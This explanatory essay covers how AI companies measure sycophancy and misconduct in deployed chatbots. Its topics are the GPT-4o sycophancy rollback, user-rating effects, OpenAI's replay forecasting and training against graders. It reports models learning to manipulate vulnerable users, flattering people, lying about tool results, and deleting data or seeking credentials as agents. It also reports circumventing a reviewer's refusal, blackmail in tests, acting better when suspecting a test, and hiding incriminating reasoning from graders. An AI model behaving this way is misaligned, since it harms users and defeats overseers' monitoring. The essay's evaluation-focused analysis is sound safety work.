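Real users also differ in how they react to flattery, and a model can learn to tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning, which made responses more likely if simulated users scored them highly. The models reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A sycophancy test with typical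 users could miss this completely. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that such targeting can happen, but not how often it does in real products.

### The April 2025 update of GPT-4o

A few months later, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI, the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

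The earlier example can show how this might happen. Suppose the main reward is *U* − 0.1*F*, and the company adds the approval score with a weight of *w*. The total reward is then

(1 + 0.8*w*)*U* + (0.2*w* − 0.1)*F*.

Flattery lowers the model's reward when *w* is below 0.5 and raises it when *w* is above 0.5. Two changes that each had the same effect as adding 0.3 to *w* would be harmless separately, but together they would cause flattery to raise the reward. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights.

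The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the version it launched. Engineers created many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH performed best in the A/B test of these finalists. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

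Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in exaggerated language. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

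OpenAI had an update with good test results, but a few experts' impressions were a reason to hold it back. The company launched it anyway, citing "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The rollout ran from April 24 to April 25. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential.

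On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model. On Tuesday, CEO Sam Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users, Fortune reported. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, the assistant was already supposed to help users and not flatter them.

The offline tests and the A/B test therefore both favored the update, and neither measured sycophancy. A larger A/B test with the same metrics would probably have led to the same decision. OpenAI could have run an offline test for sycophancy that, according to the Times, Anthropic had developed in 2022. It could also have graded a sample of the A/B test's responses for sycophancy, as it did four months later for GPT-5.

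Most users may have liked HH while a vocal minority hated it, so the angry reaction after launch doesn't prove that the A/B test was wrong about what users liked. OpenAI doesn't mention a fall in average ratings after the launch in its account.

The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, also had a problem with flattery. It dated from late March, and Altman described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in math, science and coding. Successive updates can each add a little flattery without any single A/B test measuring the total.

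### Deliberate or not?

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) attributes the sycophancy of OpenAI's model to errors in training and evaluation. Many people in AI had suspected that OpenAI made it sycophantic on purpose, but Lambert had talked to leading people who train model behavior at several companies and found that user retention wasn't a priority for them.

This is compatible with what the Times later reported about OpenAI. If the company picks the candidate model with the most return visits, it will tend to get one that keeps users talking, even if the people who train it aren't trying to do that. This could also happen if the candidates differed in flattery by accident.

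Lambert also suggests that OpenAI probably trained a reward model to predict a user's thumbs up or down, and that this model was too easy to exploit. In Lambert's view, reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". "Always" is too strong, because GPT-5 became less sycophantic when OpenAI included a sycophancy score in its rewards. In the example above, if the penalty for flattery rose from 0.1 to 0.3, flattery would lower the total reward for any *w* below 1.5. But a penalty only works on behavior that its grader detects, and a model may learn other ways to please people.

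### Who rates and who returns

Ratings come only from users who choose to click a button. Anthropic warns that these users may not be representative, and that rated conversations probably overrepresent the very helpful and the very bad. It doesn't say how few users leave ratings. Lambert thinks people click thumbs down out of frustration, but finds it less obvious who regularly clicks thumbs up.

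If few people rate answers, a change in who clicks can look like a change in satisfaction. Suppose that 90% of 100,000 answers please the user, and that users rate 0.5% of the answers that please them and 3% of those that don't. The company receives 450 thumbs up and 300 thumbs down, so 60% of the ratings are positive. Then suppose a more flattering version pleases users just as often but makes pleased users twice as likely to click thumbs up. The company now receives 900 thumbs up and the same 300 thumbs down, so 75% of the ratings are positive.

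A company can record return visits for every user, but people may come back because the chatbot solved their problem, because it didn't, or because they enjoy the praise. Someone who gets a complete answer on Monday may have no reason to return on Tuesday. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Some users returned every day for many hours. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT causes such a crisis, but a metric that counts daily users would record each of those days as a success.

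OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Daily returns are measured over a longer period than a thumbs up, but HH did well on both, so measuring over a longer period doesn't solve the problem by itself.

### Ratings of potentially harmful conversations

Data from Claude suggests that users often approve of conversations that may harm their judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say a conversation has "disempowerment potential" if it could lead the user to believe something false, or if the user hands over moral judgments or important personal decisions to the model. In one example, Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them. In another, it writes romantic messages that the user sends word for word.

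The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common serious problem was severe potential for false beliefs, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. For ratings, they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment: false beliefs, moral judgments and actions. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it doesn't arise only because people rate personal conversations more generously than coding help.

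Ratings were substantially below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had already acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgment. This is partly true by definition, because the signs often included expressions of regret, such as a user writing that a message they had sent "wasn't me". But ratings remained above average when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it, since a user who believes a false claim has no reason to mark it down.

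This evidence is weaker than an experiment because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Disempowerment potential is also broader than sycophancy, though sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a genuine wish to let someone else decide.

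Such conversations can be too rare to noticeably affect an A/B test, even if users rate them highly. Suppose they make up 5% of rated conversations and get a thumbs-up rate 8 percentage points above the rest. If a new version doubles their share to 10%, the overall rate rises by only 0.4 points. A reward model trained on individual ratings could still use these conversations to learn which answers people like when they ask about a partner or a conspiracy.

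Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts chosen to invite disempowering answers, and the reward model picked the best from larger and larger groups of them. The share of picked answers that were disempowering changed little as the groups grew. The reward model therefore neither encouraged the behavior, as users' ratings might have, nor corrected it, although the grader was noisy, which could have hidden a small effect.

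### How people react to sycophantic advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison between two kinds of answer in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum, where commenters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized the poster's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

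The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's answers, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
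| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A company that measured only the outcomes in the last two rows would choose the sycophantic chatbot. The first two rows suggest that the chatbot's users would be less likely to apologize. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received a sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

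In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues reported that participants often described a sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and used such descriptions about as often for a non-sycophantic one. People can't penalize flattery in their ratings if they mistake it for a fair assessment.

The experiments probably overstate how much people prefer flattery to good advice, because they had no neutral reply for comparison. Part of the difference in ratings may come from people's dislike of being told they are wrong. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so the disapproving chatbot presumably criticized some people who had done nothing wrong, and they would have had good reason to rate it lower. The researchers also measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

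### The reaction to GPT-5

A less flattering model can draw complaints for similar reasons. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, many users wanted the old model back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". Three days after the launch, Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back.

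Users also had reasons to complain that had nothing to do with flattery. OpenAI had removed several models without warning and replaced them with a system that chose a model automatically. This disrupted some users' work routines, and others suspected that the company was sending their questions to cheaper models. Altman called the sudden removal of models that people relied on a mistake.

OpenAI then tried to win back the users who found GPT-5 cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman announced in October that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again. Users could choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". That month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of 5% more daily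 users by the end of the year.

In December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that these signals included one-click feedback. A person who had worked on GPT-4o told them that training the model on such feedback had produced a "wow" bump in daily use. Altman believed that OpenAI could now get the benefit without the worst effects. The company was better able to notice a problem than in April, because it had since introduced tests for sycophancy.

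Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, when 0.1% of users, or roughly 100,000 people, still chose it each day. Some of them complained that they couldn't form the same kind of relationship with its replacement, GPT-5.2, because it had too many guardrails. The low figure suggests that fewer users were strongly attached to GPT-4o than the protests made it seem, but it may also be low because most people use the default model.

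### The case for listening to users

Users' reactions contain information that graders lack. A user knows whether the program they asked for runs, or whether they had the ingredients for a recipe. A sycophancy grader can give a perfect score to a model that refuses harmless requests, lectures its users or disagrees with them out of habit. People will dislike such a model and stop using it. OpenAI still considers ratings useful for this reason, and wrote after the GPT-4o episode that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

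There is also a moral argument that adults can decide for themselves whether they want a warm chatbot, and that a company is being paternalistic if it overrides their choice because it thinks it knows better. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own can disempower that user, even if the intentions are good. They also point out that deferring to someone else isn't necessarily harmful.

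Ratings are most informative where users can check the answer. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who asked for a judgment about their own behavior had no independent way to check it, and they preferred the answer that made them more certain they were right. Claude users who had adopted false beliefs also gave high ratings. A falling rating on coding help is therefore good evidence that a model has become worse at it, while a rising rating on relationship advice could mean that the advice has improved or that it has become more flattering.

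As for paternalism, users who want a friendlier chatbot could have one that still tells them when they have behaved badly. In one experiment with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply separately from its verdict. A warm, informal tone had no significant effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how they rated the reply's quality. But agreement raised the ratings in this experiment, so a company that optimizes for ratings may end up with agreement even if it only wanted warmth.

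A user's freedom to choose a flattering chatbot also doesn't determine what the company owes to other people. If a chatbot persuades someone that they don't need to apologize to their sister, the sister is harmed too. Her interests are missing from ratings and return visits because those record only the user's response.

Asking users after they have seen the results of the advice would answer some of these objections, since someone who regrets sending a message could then say so. But the Claude ratings suggest this would work less well for false beliefs, because people who seemed to have acted on such beliefs still approved of the conversations that had encouraged them.

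## Forecasting live rates by replaying real conversations

A company that can't rely on users' approval can grade live responses instead, but only once the new model is answering real people. Replaying old conversations through the new model gives an estimate of live rates before release. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published OpenAI's version, called Deployment Simulation, and compared its forecasts with the rates OpenAI measured after three launches.

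### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's researchers proceed as follows:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer, in an environment that resembles the live product as closely as they can manage.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misconduct that nobody is tracking yet.
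4. The researchers add any new kind to their list, write grading instructions for each behavior and freeze them. The share of replayed answers that the grader flags is the forecast of the live rate.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's live answers and compare the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a user asked the old model for a lentil soup recipe, then asked whether the soup could be frozen, and then mentioned that they had stopped taking their blood pressure tablets because they now eat so well. If the researchers sample the third message, the new model sees the first two exchanges, including the old model's replies, and responds to the remark about the tablets. The test can therefore include situations that nobody thought of in advance.

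Every user message has the same chance of selection, so the forecast is a rate per turn, in which heavy users count for more.

Freezing the graders keeps a change in grading from looking like a change in the model. But a frozen grader makes the same mistakes before and after release. If it misses half of all deceptive answers, the forecast and the measured live rate will agree, but both will be half the true rate. The graders detect dishonesty partly by reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than its predecessor's, so forecasts for newer models could be too low, and the check after release might not reveal it.

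### Twenty behaviors and three launches

The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last answer in each conversation for 20 behaviors. Eleven involve harmful content or vulnerable users, such as writing hateful text or encouraging emotional reliance. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

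Sycophancy isn't one of the 20. "Fabricated facts" counts only claims that the model's reasoning indicates are untrue, so it leaves out hallucinations where the reasoning gives no such indication. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well replay would forecast sycophancy or hallucination.

For the nine behaviors with challenge sets, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of the 27 cases discussed earlier, compared with 16 for the challenge sets. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay was right 12 times and the challenge sets 7 times.

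Of replay's five extra successes, three are for extremism, where there was no challenge-set prediction, and two are for violent wrongdoing. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were also retrospective, whereas the researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without having seen the outcomes. For GPT-5.4, replay and the challenge sets each got seven of nine directions right. On the four large changes, replay got all four directions right and the challenge sets got two.

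The researchers mostly judge the forecast rates themselves by their *multiplicative error*, the larger of the forecast and live rates divided by the smaller. If the live rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. OpenAI reports that the median error across all the forecasts was also 1.5.

The correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.91 on a log scale. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the live rates. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for simply assuming that GPT-5.2's live rates would persist.

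### Replay against assuming no change

The table compares these two ways of forecasting for eight of the 20 behaviors. All rates are per 100,000 turns. "Lying about tools" means misreporting or inventing a tool's results, and "confirmation hacking" means asking needless questions instead of doing the task. "Calculator hacking", first seen in GPT-5.1, means using the web browser as a calculator.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Error of replay | Error of assuming no change |
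|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
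| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The results didn't support Williams and colleagues' prediction that replay would beat the assumption of no change. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The median multiplicative error was about 1.5 for both methods.

This test scored forecasts by negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a forecast more the less probable it makes the observed number of failures. This score gives common behaviors much more weight than rare ones, so the 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts hurt replay's score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did. Lying about tools helped replay about as much as fabricated facts hurt it. Without fabricated facts, replay would have had the better average. The test couldn't separate the two methods, but its result depends too heavily on a few behaviors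 to show that they are equally good.

Replay had a smaller multiplicative error than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. Grouping the behaviors this way makes replay likely to compare better in the first group, because assuming no change is off by a factor of at least 1.5 there and by less in the second. Nobody knows before release which group a behavior belongs to. Still, a company most needs warning of large changes, and assuming no change can never provide it.

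Calculator hacking is the worst failure for the same reason. Going by the forecast of 1.7, the behavior had almost disappeared, but it was about to triple. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Revised forecasts and a late correction

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's shorter announcement calls the forecasts "pre-registered" and doesn't mention the revision. Revising the forecasts was reasonable because the researchers hadn't seen the outcomes, but anyone deciding whether to launch GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts.

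This affects the comparison with the live rates that the researchers predicted from challenge sets.

| Stage | Categories where replay scored better | p-value for the average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before release, March 6 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, April 20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and corrected an error in how they had calculated the challenge sets' predictions. The correction made the predictions more accurate. The researchers therefore don't treat the final result as confirming their hypothesis, even though the p-value is below 0.05.

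They also found a copying error in the other comparison. The registered live rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2 was 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Even with this error in its favor, replay hadn't been significantly better than that assumption (p = 0.20).

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay differs from the live product. To separate these, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own live conversations a second time. Write *F* for the forecast, in which GPT-5.4 answers messages to GPT-5.2, *S* for the rate when it answers messages from its own conversations, and *L* for its live rate. Then

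*F* / *L* = (*F* / *S*) × (*S* / *L*).

*F* / *S* measures the effect of different conversations, because both rates come from the same model in the same replay environment. *S* / *L* measures the effect of the environment, because both rates come from the same model and conversations from the same period. If different conversations double the rate and the environment halves it, the two effects cancel and the forecast is exactly right by accident.

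Different conversations changed GPT-5.4's rates by a factor of at most about 2.5, so the largest errors came mainly from the environment. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Even when GPT-5.4 answered its own users' messages again, the replay produced at most about 4 cases per 100,000 turns, compared with 35 in the live product.

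Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software for generating the answers and the live product's. They have since fixed this. Removing personal details from the conversations may cause other errors. In April, OpenAI suspected that this step had produced false alarms for fabricated facts in its GPT-5.5 forecasts.

The replay environment was the main problem, which is encouraging because engineers can improve it but can't know in advance what people will ask a new model. The factor of 2.5 comes from a single launch, though, and a major new feature could change people's requests much more.

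A company can remove part of the environment's effect by replaying the old model too and comparing the two replay rates. For harassment, comparing GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 with GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0 suggests a fall of 35%. But GPT-5.2's replay rate was 37.6, so the new model's replay rate was only 3% lower. The live rate actually rose by 13%. The researchers used such pairs of replay rates to forecast direction, so a bias that affected both models equally did not change those forecasts.

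The same idea can be used to forecast the live rate:

Forecast = old model's live rate × (new model's replay rate / old model's replay rate).

For harassment, the formula gives 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the plain forecast of 36.5. Across the nine behaviors for which the paper lists both replay rates, the median error for GPT-5.4 is 1.25 with the formula, 1.5 with the plain replay forecast, and 1.35 when assuming no change. Nine behaviors and one launch are too few to establish that the formula is better. The formula also fails when the environment affects the two models differently.

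### When the model uses tools

Replay is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and their results depend on files, servers and the effects of earlier calls. OpenAI often can't restore all of this to its original state. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the damage the researchers want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the agent's tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes what the command would have returned. They tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex with GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each. They then showed the real and simulated versions in random order to a judge built on GPT-5.4 and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the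 time.

The researchers improved the simulator by giving it four kinds of help:

- It could read the original run, so an identical command could get an identical result, including a temporary outage.
- It had a copy of the code from the time of the task, in which it could actually run commands that didn't need the network.
- It could search a database of real tool responses from other conversations.
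- It had read-only access to network services.

With all four, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks also gave misconduct rates close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error. This second check matters more for forecasting, because a simulation can look realistic to a judge and still produce a particular failure too rarely.

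Both results come from tasks where the researchers had the complete code. The original run is also less useful when the new model takes a different approach from the old one, because the simulator has less to base its results on. These may be the cases where the new model is most likely to fail in new ways.

### Replay without private data

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would have the lower live rate.

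Replay forecasts are more useful to outsiders than to OpenAI. OpenAI can use the previous model's live rates as its forecast, and these are often about as accurate as replay. Outsiders usually don't know those rates, so they can learn something new even from a forecast that is off by a factor of two or three.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with live rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Replaying WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its live rate, although much older models had written the earlier answers in those conversations.

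WildChat did much worse on six behaviors that the researchers associate with agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. The errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. But the researchers also report a mean error of only 3.6 for all misalignment categories, which include these six, so either a few extreme cases dominate the 37-fold figure or they averaged it differently. It isn't surprising that WildChat is a poor guide to agents, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% consist of only a greeting.

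Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the mean error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, roughly tripling, because concealed uncertainty is hard to detect from the answer alone.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether anything in each answer was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misconduct in artificial conversations. In 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models, both methods ranked the two models in the same order.

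Such close agreement is odd, since most WildChat conversations offer little opportunity for serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely measure ordinary quality, such as whether a model hallucinates or refuses at the right times. The judge may also have favored models from its own company. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the models' ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. And since Petri is another offline test, its agreement with the WildChat results doesn't show that WildChat can predict live rates for Claude or Gemini.

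### Replaying known failures

Anthropic's stress test also has new models continue real conversations, but only ones in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Selecting conversations this way can make new models look less sycophantic than the earlier ones even when they aren't.

Suppose an old model answers 1,000 messages. On 900 of them it has a 2% chance of being sycophantic, and on the other 100 it has a 40% chance. It will give about 18 sycophantic answers in the first group and 40 in the second, for an overall rate of 5.8%. An evaluator keeps only these 58 conversations and has the same model answer them again. The expected number of sycophantic answers is now

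18 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.4 = 16.4,

or 28% of the 58. The rate has fallen from 100% to 28% although the model hasn't changed, because many of the original failures were bad luck. If a new model also scores 28%, it is no better than the old one. To find out whether the new model has improved, the evaluator must have both models write fresh answers to the same messages.

Even when both models generate fresh answers, the test is still biased against the model that supplied the failures, as any challenge set is. In this example, a new model with the same overall rate of 5.8%, but whose failures came from an unrelated set of messages, would look almost five times as good as the old one.

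Anthropic doesn't say outright in the main text of its post whether the older models answered again. But the caption for the results describes models receiving the selected conversations and then a grade for "the new response", and the post compares Opus 4.7's rate with Opus 4.6's. This suggests that Opus 4.6 also wrote new answers, in which case luck in the original answers can't explain why the newer model's rate was half as high. If Anthropic had instead counted the original failures, the halving would be little evidence of improvement, since the rate in the example fell by 72% even though the model was unchanged.

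The remaining bias depends on which models produced the failures. Anthropic says only that they came from "prior generations of models", and its two examples of bad answers come from Sonnet 4.6. If few of the conversations came from Opus 4.6, selecting them would have disadvantaged that model less.

Deployment Simulation avoids the problem by choosing messages regardless of how the old model answered them, so when the old model answers them again, its failure rate should match its live rate except for differences caused by chance or the environment.

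### Forecasts in system cards since June 2026

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published ten days after the research, the forecasts compare two replays. Both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered messages from GPT-5.5's ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI found four changes that it considered statistically significant:

| Behavior | Forecast change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | +40% |
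| Disallowed mental-health answers | about −40% |
| Misrepresenting completed work | about −30% |
| Concealing uncertainty | −10% |

OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for the number of behaviors. With about 20 behaviors, chance alone could produce around two significant results, so some of the four may be false positives.

The replay environment still caused errors. When GPT-5.5 re-answered messages from its own conversations, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Some of the misalignment errors were too large to plausibly be due to chance. An error of 1.5 is much larger than a forecast change of 10%, so the forecast is only useful if the environment affects both models almost equally.

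OpenAI had also published replay forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April, but didn't check them against live rates. In June it said its replay software had changed too much for a fair comparison. The forecast harassment rate fell from about 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 in April to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the replay found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the sixfold drop in the forecast therefore probably comes from changes in the measurement. OpenAI said it would make checking its forecasts a priority for future cards.

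The forecasts for coding agents have been checked at least roughly against real use. Replays of OpenAI employees' tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI then saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored employees' actual use of the model.

The September forecast for GPT-6 Astra was more favorable. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last part of the same 54,218 employee tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for such serious misconduct, 53% fewer than Sol's 73, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

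The simulation was still imperfect. A judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol picked Astra's simulated run over the real one 42.6% of the time, below the 50% that guessing would give. Astra also mentioned being tested more often than Sol did, and suspecting a test could have made it behave better in replay than in real use. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this doesn't rule out an effect from suspicions that Astra didn't mention. OpenAI regards the result mainly as evidence about risks inside the company, because its employees use Codex differently from its customers.

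## Which measurement should decide training and launches

A company may have an offline score, a replay forecast, a live rate and users' ratings for the same behavior, and these measurements may disagree. The company should choose which one to act on based on the decision it has to make.

### What to reward in training

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer the model tries, usually long before the new model's rate on live traffic can be measured. The company therefore has to use either a grader's verdicts on stored prompts or a prediction of what users will like as the reward. The measure it chooses is then no longer an independent check on the trained model.

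Suppose a model gives 20 sycophantic answers to 100 prompts. The grader catches 16 and misses four in which the flattery is subtle. Training against this grader removes 12 of the 16 and none of the four. The graded rate falls by 75%, from 16% to 4%, while the true rate falls by 60%, from 20% to 8%. If the model had instead learned to phrase those 12 answers too subtly for the grader to catch, the graded rate would have fallen by the same 75%, but the true rate would have stayed at 20%.

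A grader's misses cancel out in a comparison of two models only if it misses the same share of cases from each. In the first case above, the grader caught 80% of sycophantic answers before training and only half afterward.

For GPT-5, OpenAI used sycophancy scores on production-like conversations as a reward, so the drop in sycophancy on its offline test may partly reflect training on similar prompts. The drops in live traffic are better evidence because users wrote those prompts after the training. New prompts don't make the grader independent, though, so a company that wants a full check should grade the live sample with a grader that wasn't used in training and have people read some of the answers.

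In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail someone to reach its goal. After they trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation, its rate of misconduct fell from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such data to about 1%.

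However, training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common. They got the same improvement on the test from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Although the two models scored equally on the test, the one trained on advice did better in an audit.

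The same thing happened in a released model. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, where its blackmail rate was near zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. Sycophancy is broader, since a model can flatter people about their poems, business plans or marriages.

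A company can keep some tests out of training. OpenAI built several alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after the model had finished training. In one, an automatic reviewer refused to let the model run a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. Half of the prompts in the jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to make training data. But reserved tests become less reliable with reuse. If the company changes its training after each disappointing result, or picks the best of 20 checkpoints by their scores on a reserved test, it is still training on that test, though more slowly.

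The company also needs to measure whether the model is too discouraging, because penalizing flattery can make it so. Anthropic reported that hallucination and sycophancy fell markedly from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, while "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging or moralizing, increased slightly.

Users' reactions can still serve as a reward in a limited role. OpenAI trained GPT-5's router on signals including which responses users preferred, when they switched models, and measured correctness. A user who switches to a slower model probably wanted a more careful answer. But because the router was trained on switching, a fall in switching would be weak evidence that it had improved.

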